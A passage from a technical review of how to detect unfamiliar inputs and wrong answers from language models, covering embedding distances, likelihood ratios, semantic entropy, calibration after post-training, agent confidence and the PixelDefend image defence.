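The alternative that Ren and colleagues propose uses embeddings, the vectors of numbers with which a network represents text internally. They average the vectors in the network's last layer over all tokens to get one vector $z$ per text. They then fit one Gaussian to the embeddings of familiar text, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and another to those of varied web text, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The score is the relative Mahalanobis distance:

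$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Each term is a squared distance that gives more weight to directions in which the embeddings vary little. A text with squared distances of 30 from the BBC cluster and 28 from the web cluster is unusual relative to both, but its score is only 2. A text with distances of 30 and 15 scores 15, because it resembles ordinary web text much more than BBC news. Apart from constants, each term is −2 times a Gaussian log-density, so the score is again a likelihood ratio, but between densities of learned features.

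The relative distance computed on the summaries had an AUROC of 0.958 against CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.998 against Reddit. Most of the gain on CNN and the Daily Mail came from the embeddings, because the distance to the BBC cluster alone reached 0.944. The subtraction mattered more for embeddings of the articles, where it raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828.

For translation, the relative distance of the English input reached 0.840 on medical text and 0.959 on IT text, but only 0.389 on legal text. The legal test set shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set. Its translations were also the best, with a quality score of 0.781, so an operator would lose nothing by missing this shift.

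### Choosing which outputs to show

Legal text is a reason not to reject all unfamiliar input, so Ren and colleagues also tested selective generation, in which a system shows an output only if its predicted quality is high enough. People rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues.

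The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matches these ratings, measured by Kendall's rank correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order). The combined score is the sum of a summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and relative distance. The consistency check uses a separate model to test whether the summary follows from the article.

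| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chat | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Consistency check | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

Perplexity gives some information about summary quality for BBC articles but almost none for chat dialogues. With 100 summaries, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the true correlation behind the observed 0.068 for dialogues could easily be zero. Relative distance, by contrast, is a poor guide to which BBC summaries are good, but it can be used to identify the sources on which the summariser does badly.

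When all four sources are mixed, the combined score outperforms the others. It rejects the Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and almost none of the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until it has rejected about 30% of the total. On BBC articles alone, however, the consistency check does better. In translation, the combined score also raised the correlation with automatic quality scores on mixed text from 0.286 to 0.361.

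### A fine-tuned model and its own base

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, return to the probability of the input text itself. They compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, which stands in for the unknown density of unfamiliar text in the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x)=\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

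A low log-likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ marks a text as unfamiliar. (Zhang and colleagues invert the ratio, which changes only the sign of $\Lambda$.) Suppose a model fine-tuned on contracts gives a contract clause a log-likelihood of −40, while its base model gives −50. Then $\Lambda$ is −40 − (−50) = +10. If the fine-tuned model gives a recipe −63 and the base model gives it −60, $\Lambda$ is −3.

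In the main test, the familiar text was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. The unfamiliar text included SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. With the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. This likelihood inversion is more extreme than the usual ones for house numbers. But by the paper's notation, the plain likelihood comes from the base model, which was not trained on the familiar text, so the comparison does not show how badly the fine-tuned model's likelihood would do by itself.

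### Text length

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.008 result to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than review sentences and total log-probability falls as a text gets longer. For example, a 300-token post with a log-probability of −3 nats per token has a total of −900 nats. A 25-token review sentence at −5 nats per token has a higher total, −125 nats, even though each of its tokens is less probable under the model.

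The results on the other collections support this explanation. The AUROC of plain likelihood was 0.002 for picture captions, 0.008 for the review sentences and 0.063 for RTE, whose items are pairs of passages. It rose to 0.755 for IMDB film reviews, which often run to several paragraphs. Length therefore probably accounts for most of the inversion. Zhang and colleagues report no test of likelihood averaged per token, so we can't tell how much of the inversion would remain after correcting for length.

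Dividing by the number of tokens would not have removed the length bias, because the average is biased in the opposite direction. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context, as *LMD3* (2024) explains, so perplexity usually falls as a text gets longer. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found this in well-written Wikipedia sentences, and also found that perplexity varied widely among sentences under 25 tokens. In an example from *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long string of nonsense words before a Chinese sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

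More recent models behave the same way. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that average log-probability rises steadily from the start of a response to its end. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists perplexities under Llama 3.1 for exam questions in many subjects. Law questions averaged 6.1, while management questions, about a ninth as long, averaged 17.4. The subject also matters, since fairly short questions on college mathematics averaged 6.5.

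Averaging per token would thus favour the long newsgroup posts over the short review sentences. It might give a respectable AUROC because the texts differ in length, not subject, and do badly if the familiar and unfamiliar collections were swapped. A sounder correction compares each text with familiar texts of the same length, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) does for sentences.

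The ratio removes much of the length effect because both models score the same tokens, but the remaining difference adds up over the text. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of familiar text by 0.2 nats per token and that of unfamiliar text by 0.02. A familiar sentence of 20 tokens then has a ratio of 4, and an unfamiliar document of 400 tokens has a ratio of 8, so the document looks more familiar. This effect would help the ratio in the newsgroup test, where the familiar texts were long. It cannot fully explain the ratio's success, though, because the ratio also reached 1.000 against the long IMDB reviews.

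### Similar requests and spam

Zhang and colleagues also tested the ratio on harder pairs. In three datasets of short requests to digital assistants, they treated some types of request as familiar and others as unfamiliar. For four datasets of legitimate messages and spam, they fine-tuned the model only on legitimate messages. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Dataset | Contents | Plain likelihood | Ratio |
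|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | Requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | Requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | Requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ling | Email | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| Enron | Email | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin | Email | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SMS | Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Plain likelihood works quite well on the requests, which are all short. If these scores also come from the base model, they were computed without information about which requests are familiar, so the unfamiliar ones must have been longer or less predictable as English. On CLINC150, a method that used the labels of the 150 familiar request types reached 0.982, well above the ratio.

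The likelihood ratio detects spam text messages less well than plain likelihood does. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages do not look like the natural language that the base model represents. A misspelt word is improbable under both models, so taking the ratio cancels the low probability that would have flagged the message. The ratio did even worse with the larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, scoring 0.810. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the comparison model on examples of spam, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 1.000, but an operator rarely has examples of the unfamiliar text in advance.

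### Questions and their answers

A question may be too short to show which domain it belongs to, so Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer it and look for signs of unfamiliarity in the answer. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics was asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants. It responded that 30 of the 50 states have them, calculated that this is 60%, multiplied 60% by 50 and gave the answer as 30.

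The comparison covers four versions of the ratio, computed on the question $q$ alone, the answer $a$ alone, the question and answer together, and the answer given the question. The unfamiliar questions in the table come from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model's domain | Unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
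|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Medicine | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
| Medicine | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

The answer-only ratio, which Zhang and colleagues call consistently the best, is the only version that never falls below 0.5 in this table. However, a different version scores highest in each domain, and the answer-only ratio does so only in law. Its advantage in staying above 0.5 is also narrow, since it fell to 0.496 for a larger mathematics model with school-level word problems as the familiar text. An operator without unfamiliar questions to test on would not know which version to choose.

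The fourth version has a weakness that follows from how the answers arise. The fine-tuned model writes the answer by sampling from its own probabilities, so the average ratio over its possible answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid q)}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid q)}{p_{\text{base}}(a\mid q)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid q)\right)\ge 0$$

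This measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's answers to that question. If fine-tuning changed the answers to unfamiliar questions more than the answers to familiar ones, the unfamiliar questions will look more familiar. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the law model's AUROC for this version was 0.005.

The failures of the question-only ratio may have a simpler cause. Training for question answering often rewards the model only for predicting the answer, which does little to teach it what familiar questions look like.

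### Access to the models

To compute the ratio, an operator has to run both models on every text and get the probability each assigns to every token. This is practical with open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) points out that proprietary models often do not provide these probabilities. A company that fine-tunes a proprietary model through its supplier may see only the text the model generates.

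Embeddings require only one model, though they too are usually unavailable when the supplier returns only text. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) measured distances between embeddings from LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. When the familiar text was newsgroup posts or review sentences, the AUROC against other domains was at least 0.990 at every model size. This makes the ratio's perfect scores on distant domains less impressive.

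The embeddings worked less well when unfamiliar text resembled familiar text. When half of the banking request types in CLINC150 were familiar and the other half unfamiliar, cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings, reached 0.891 with the smallest model and 0.956 with the largest. Scores based on the probabilities of the class names were much lower, at 0.720 and 0.823.

### What counts as familiar

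Whether a text is familiar to a fine-tuned model depends on which training text it is compared with. For a model fine-tuned on contracts, a well-written medical article is unlike the fine-tuning text but similar to the text the base model learned from, which probably included many medical articles. A contract full of typing errors may resemble the fine-tuning text more than the base model's training text. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods addresses similarity to the fine-tuning text, while the perplexity of a single model mixes both kinds of similarity.

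Haller and colleagues use perplexity to estimate how rare a text is in a model's training data. They checked this on OLMo, whose training text is public, by counting how often six-token sequences from a set of statements occurred in that text. They repeated the count for twelve versions of the set, including some with typing errors, unusual word order or a translation into another language. Perplexity and the logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69, so rarer text tended to have higher perplexity. This correlation is between averages over whole sets and may be weaker for single documents. Negating the statements turned true ones into false ones but left the average perplexity unchanged.

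Some researchers use "familiar" more narrowly, to mean that the text itself was in the training data. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) compares methods including one that uses low perplexity as a sign that a model has already seen a test question. A famous speech that the base model has memorised could therefore have a very low perplexity under a model fine-tuned on contracts, and a perplexity alarm would not flag it as out of domain.

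The distinction matters when a deployed model gains new users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models on real chatbot requests. They tested each model on requests from a later period, a different group of users or a different place. For comparison, a model fine-tuned on requests like those in the test answered the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

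The table compares two measures of shift with the results. MAUVE compares the embeddings of two collections and is close to 1 when they are alike. The perplexities are rescaled, and higher values mean a larger shift.

| Change | MAUVE | Perplexity | Lost to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.96 | 0.0086 | – |
| Later period | 0.54 | 0.0100 | 44% |
| Other users | 0.61 | 0.0075 | 88% |
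| Other place | 0.05 | 0.0186 | 88% |

Perplexity barely changed with the change of period, and it was lower for new users than for a random split, although the models did far worse than their rivals on the new users' requests. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the base models had seen so much text that they assigned few requests a low probability. If fine-tuning trained the models only on the responses, as is common, it would also have done little to teach them the distribution of requests. MAUVE detected all three changes, but it also predicted the loss of performance poorly, rating the change of users as the mildest.

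Subtracting the base model's log-likelihood, which gives a likelihood ratio, might remove the influence of its earlier training, but Seegmiller and Preum tested perplexity only under the fine-tuned models. The evidence for the ratio comes from Llama 2 and Mistral, both released in 2023. Zhang and colleagues argue that the ratio works better with larger models, citing an earlier study in which it did worse than another method with the much smaller GPT-2. But their own results show no steady gain between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so it is hard to predict how well the ratio would work with current models.

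## Spotting wrong answers from language models

A language model can be wrong about a subject it knows well, and a check for unfamiliar text will miss such errors. An obvious alternative is to use the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The model computes this probability as it writes, so using it takes almost no extra computation wherever the supplier discloses token probabilities. In the tests on summaries, perplexity gave some information about which BBC summaries were good. Factual questions allow a stricter test because most answers are either right or wrong.

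### Probability, phrasing and meaning

The sequence probability $p(a\mid q)$ of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the question and the preceding tokens. A low value counts as a warning that the answer may be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) describes the usual shortcut of scoring one answer, built by taking the most probable token at each step.

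An answer's sequence probability, like the total log-probability of a document, falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. The length-normalised probability, $p(a\mid q)^{1/L}$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, is 0.9 for both. It is the reciprocal of perplexity, so the two rank answers identically. According to *SeSE* (2025), normalising this way assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length.

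Normalising for length can also hide an uncertain word. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and gives this single token a probability of 0.5. If it instead writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first five words and still 0.5 for "Sydney", the normalised probability rises to 0.88.

Sequence probability can also mislead when a model splits its probability among several phrasings of the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model may name the French capital as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Suppose it gives these two answers probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, and "Lyon" 0.15. The most likely single answer has a probability of only 0.45, although the model gives Paris 0.85 in total. On another question, the same model might give "Sydney"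 and "Canberra" 0.50 each. Sequence probability would then rank the answer to the second question as safer, even though the model is evenly split between two cities.

Semantic entropy corrects this by measuring uncertainty over meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a second model to group answers that imply each other.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group $c$ and rescale the totals to sum to 1, which gives $P(c)$.
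4. Compute $-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$, where a high value is a warning.

The Paris question has two groups, with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, which give a semantic entropy of 0.42 nats. The coin toss has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, so it now correctly ranks as the more uncertain of the two. A simpler version needs no token probabilities because it estimates $P(c)$ as each group's share of the samples.

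The method requires several answers per question and a grouping step that can fail. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) observes that newer models write longer responses, which weakens the method because two long answers rarely say exactly the same thing. If ten samples fall into ten groups, the simpler version gives $\log 10$, or 2.30, regardless of the question.

### Simple scores against costlier ones

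*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 scores on five models, using 539 questions that each come in three versions. One version has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one leaves out a detail needed to answer. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human grader in at least 98% of checked cases.

The table gives AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones, first for questions with a single right answer and then for questions with several. Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies on samples close in meaning to the main answer. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives, when asked, that its answer is right.

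| Model | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | Semantic entropy | Semantic density | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.796 / 0.789 | 0.752 / 0.720 | 0.807 / 0.813 | 0.872 / 0.763 | 0.691 / 0.607 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.778 / 0.721 | 0.767 / 0.719 | 0.804 / 0.738 | 0.799 / 0.700 | 0.723 / 0.676 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.772 / 0.770 | 0.777 / 0.756 | 0.767 / 0.761 | 0.750 / 0.745 | 0.793 / 0.701 |
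| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.812 / 0.632 | 0.782 / 0.610 | 0.847 / 0.648 | 0.882 / 0.608 | 0.819 / 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 / 0.629 | 0.727 / 0.598 | 0.731 / 0.620 | 0.794 / 0.601 | 0.921 / 0.625 |
| Average | 0.776 / 0.708 | 0.761 / 0.681 | 0.791 / 0.716 | 0.819 / 0.683 | 0.789 / 0.626 |

Sequence probability carries information about whether an answer is correct. When there was a single right answer, semantic entropy improved on sequence probability by only 0.015 on average and took several times the computation. Semantic density improved on it more, but did worse than sequence probability when several answers were acceptable.

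The figures for GPT-4.1 are the least certain, because it got only 28 of the single-answer questions wrong. Its stated confidence of 0.921 is still striking. A stronger model may be better at judging its own answers, though the advantage disappeared on questions with several answers. The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 do not provide token probabilities, so the researchers could test only scores that do not need them.

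Results also depend heavily on the questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.769 for the small Llama 3.2 1B on one benchmark and 0.540 on another, where the model was hardly ever right.

Simple scores perform well outside question answering. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) added two tasks that software can grade exactly: completing code and writing text under set constraints. They ranked the scores with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, treating each combination of model and dataset as a game. No score was best everywhere, but sequence probability was among the better ones for code, where answers are long.

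### Several right answers and unclear questions

A request to name a desert animal has many good answers, and a model that has learned them spreads its probability over them. With $N$ equally likely answers, each has probability $1/N$ and a negative log-probability of $\log N$. For four answers this is 1.39 nats, the same as for a blind guess among four options. Semantic entropy does not help, because "camel" and "scorpion" have different meanings.

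This explains why scores fell most for the largest models in the table. The two smaller models whose scores barely changed, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, may know only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it. An alarm based on probability can thus penalise a model for knowing more valid answers.

Unclear questions produce the opposite error. A model asked when "that building" was constructed should ask which building. The five models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of such cases, and three of them never did. Otherwise, they picked an interpretation and answered with less apparent doubt than in their wrong answers to clear questions. Mixing these questions with the single-answer ones lowered the average AUROC of sequence probability from 0.776 to 0.732.

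A model that lacks the knowledge to answer should search for it or refuse, and a model given an unclear question should ask for clarification. If several answers are valid, nothing needs to be done. An operator cannot tell from a single number which of these cases applies.

### How the grading changes the ranking

All these AUROCs depend on how answers are labeled correct or incorrect. Older benchmarks often count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, while newer ones use another language model as the judge. Ielanskyi's group found that the two methods produce different labels, which changes which warning score ranks best.

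To test how much the choice of grading method matters, the researchers evaluated each score using the method that gave it the best results. The table compares how often each score then ranked in the top three on question-answering datasets with how often it did so under an average of several judges.

| Score | Average of judges | Most favourable grading |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.375 | 0.688 |
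| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Least probable token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |

A researcher who could choose the grading could make almost any of these methods look like one of the best. The last row is the most awkward for the field, because simply counting tokens reached the top three more often than perplexity did.

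Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that length normalisation is harmful in nearly every setting. The table supports this for perplexity but not for semantic entropy, which did much better on these datasets when normalised.

Random grading errors are less of a problem than biased ones. If a judge wrongly flips a share $p$ of the grades at random, the measured AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=(1-2p)\,\text{AUROC}+p$$

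Flipping 10% of grades lowers a true value of 0.80 to a measured 0.74. Every score's measured value shrinks towards 0.5, but with enough data the ranking stays the same. A judge that tends to mark long answers wrong, however, inflates the measured performance of any score that tracks length. With a single judge, the estimated performance of a score could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, more than the average gap between sequence probability and semantic entropy in the comparison above. Using four varied judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

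### A wrong copy with almost the same perplexity

Averaging over tokens can make a wrong answer nearly invisible. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for a simple task, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings, a condition that most common ways of encoding word order meet. It has four steps:

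1. Suppose the model correctly copies a string $\alpha$ cut off at any length, always giving the right bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin.
2. By an earlier continuity theorem, changing a small enough share of the input's symbols barely changes the output probabilities.
3. Flip one bit of a very long piece of $\alpha$ and call the result $\beta$. One bit is a tiny share of the input, so the model still writes $\alpha$, which is now wrong.
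4. The log-perplexity of the correct copy, $\beta$, is an average over $N$ bits, and only the flipped bit adds a large term. If the model gives that bit a probability of 0.0001, the term is 9.2 nats. Over 10,000 bits, it raises the average by 0.0009.

The theorem implies that if a model confidently copies one long string, there is another that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. The theorem does not establish how long the string must be or how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

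The researchers tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, by asking it to copy rows of 0s, with and without a final 1, at many lengths. As the rows grew, the output probabilities for the two inputs grew closer. The model stayed confident about the 0s at most lengths, but its probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, and the two perplexities converged. The curves were noisy because Gemma has a large vocabulary and sometimes predicted the end of the line or its turn too early. The prediction also held for a transformer trained only on copying.

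The proof uses the perplexity of the correct copy, which an operator does not have. An alarm would have to score the model's own output, a case covered by a further result. If the model gives each of the $N$ bits of $\alpha$ a probability of at least $1-\gamma$ when copying $\alpha$, and the flipped bit changes these probabilities by at most $\epsilon$, the model writes $\alpha$ in reply to $\beta$ with probability at least $1-N(\gamma+\epsilon)$. With $\gamma+\epsilon=0.00001$ and 10,000 bits, that is 0.9. Even the sequence probability, which is not normalised for length, would then give no warning. This holds only if $\epsilon$ is small enough for the given length, which the theorem does not guarantee.

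### Choosing a model and flagging an answer

Veličković and colleagues also ask whether perplexity picks the more accurate of two models. They consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always has the same confidence $c$ in its choice. If a share $A$ of its choices are right, its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

$$-A\log c-(1-A)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is 80% accurate and 80% confident has a log-perplexity of $0.8\times0.223+0.2\times1.609=0.50$. One that is 85% accurate and 99% confident has a log-perplexity of $0.85\times0.010+0.15\times4.605=0.70$. Lower is better, so the less accurate model ranks higher on perplexity. The second model would need to be 89.3% accurate to match the first.

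Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. The second model assigns probabilities near 1 to its answers but is wrong 15% of the time, so a user who relies on those probabilities has good reason to prefer the first model. The second is the better choice for a user who only wants right answers.

Neither model's confidence would help flag individual wrong answers, because it is the same for right and wrong answers (an AUROC of 0.5). A third model, also 80% accurate, might be 60% confident when right and 55% confident when wrong. Its log-perplexity would be 0.57, worse than the first model's 0.50, but a threshold between 55% and 60% would catch every error without flagging any right answers. Average perplexity on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a model's probabilities can flag wrong answers.

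In one experiment, the mismatch between perplexity and accuracy grew under distribution shift. Veličković's group trained a transformer to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 bits), perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the copies, close to the ideal of −1. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

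### Calibration after post-training

Most people use models that have been post-trained, which means developers have trained a base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training tends to damage calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version in the usual chat format.

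| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

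Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The training added 0.131 to the calibration error on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model is more confident in an answer when it is presented as the model's own than when it is presented as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

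Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are well calibrated, even about the meaning of their answers. If a base model gave its most likely answers 70% probability but only 60% of them were right, lowering those probabilities would reduce its training loss. Training should therefore remove such an error whenever the correction is easy to learn, which requires the model to anticipate the likely meaning of its answer before it starts writing. The argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. In their experiments, base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but models tuned with reinforcement learning were not reliably so. Calibration also failed when models reasoned step by step, perhaps because a model cannot predict in advance what answer its reasoning will reach.

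Other work suggests how this overconfidence arises. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of a model's first token falls steadily during reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the probabilities become more concentrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) identifies benchmarks as another cause, since most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

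Tuning may harm calibration less when the model writes its own answer. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared 15 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning worsened many measures of calibration on multiple-choice questions, but some measures improved on open-ended questions.

Poor calibration does not necessarily stop a model's confidence from helping to flag wrong answers. If tuning raises confidence from 0.6 to 0.90 on wrong answers and from 0.8 to 0.97 on right ones, the AUROC is unchanged because the right answers still score higher. But a threshold of 0.7 chosen on the base model would now miss every error, so operators have to reset their thresholds after any further training. Good calibration evidently does not ensure that a score separates right answers from wrong ones either.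 Ielanskyi's group found that uncertainty scores did poorly on base models, where random numbers earned a high Elo rating.

### Agents that change direction

An agent that searches the web for an answer may take dozens of steps, so an early warning of failure would save a lot of computation. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a warning is possible. Five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters attempted 646 hard research questions, eight times each. At every step, the researchers recorded the model's stated confidence and several scores based on token probabilities, including perplexity.

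Halfway through a run, none of these signals had an average AUROC above 0.60 for predicting failure, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. At the last step, the average AUROC jumped to 0.85 for stated confidence, while for perplexity it was only 0.67 and varied widely between models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, perplexity averaged over the whole run had AUROCs between 0.27 and 0.39, so its failed runs tended to look more predictable than its successful ones.

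Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to agents switching approaches during a run. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 65% to 70% confidence, then found the man by another route, so its early confidence was about a search it had abandoned. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last switch, and the correlation grew steadily afterwards. This pattern also held within easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone does not explain it.

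The wording of the prompt may have contributed. In the main experiment, the prompt was about how likely a step was to bring useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. Two other prompts about the final answer produced the same pattern, but they were tested on only one model and two benchmarks. An operator also cannot know during a run when it is half over, a difficulty the researchers did not face.

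Early confidence was more useful when the agents worked at a computer's command line, where its AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Commands change files, so an agent cannot abandon a bad start as easily as it can abandon a fruitless search, and switches were less common.

For research questions, Li's group recommends letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped. A more promising early signal came from a second model that read the unfinished run and looked for repeated failed searches. Halfway through BrowseComp runs by one model, GLM-4.7, this signal reached an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

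## Detecting images altered to deceive a classifier

Most of the errors described so far are accidents, but people can also cause them deliberately with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In a typical experiment, the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 of its 256 levels, which people can barely see. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, attacked a classifier that was right on 92% of new CIFAR-10 photographs. Random noise of this size lowered its accuracy to 87%, and the most effective attack lowered it to 0%.

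### Ranking an image against the training set

Song and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability, even though they are very close to real photographs. Classifiers would then fail on these images because almost none of their training data came from those regions. If so, a good density model could detect altered images without knowledge of the attack or the classifier.

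To test this, they trained PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. For each new image, they counted how many of the $N$ training images had a likelihood no higher than its own. If that number is $T$, the image's rank is

$$p=\frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

For unaltered images, $p$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 50,000 training images, an image whose likelihood equals or exceeds that of only 499 of them has a $p$ of 0.01, so flagging images at or below that value should falsely flag about 1% of unaltered images. Adversarial images tended to have low ranks, especially when the attack made larger changes.

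Random noise also lowered the likelihood, although it had little effect on the classifier. The score therefore detected altered pixels whether or not the changes deceived the classifier. Song and colleagues noticed that PixelCNN was good at detecting changes that lowered the likelihood, but not changes that raised it.

PixelDefend is a defence that repairs images instead of rejecting them. It replaces each colour value in turn with the value, within 16 levels of the original, to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability. The classifier then labels the repaired image. Under the most effective attack, this raised accuracy from 0% to 46%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 92% to 85%. Accuracy under attack reached 70% when PixelDefend repaired only improbable images and the classifier had undergone adversarial training, which means training on altered images with their correct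 labels.

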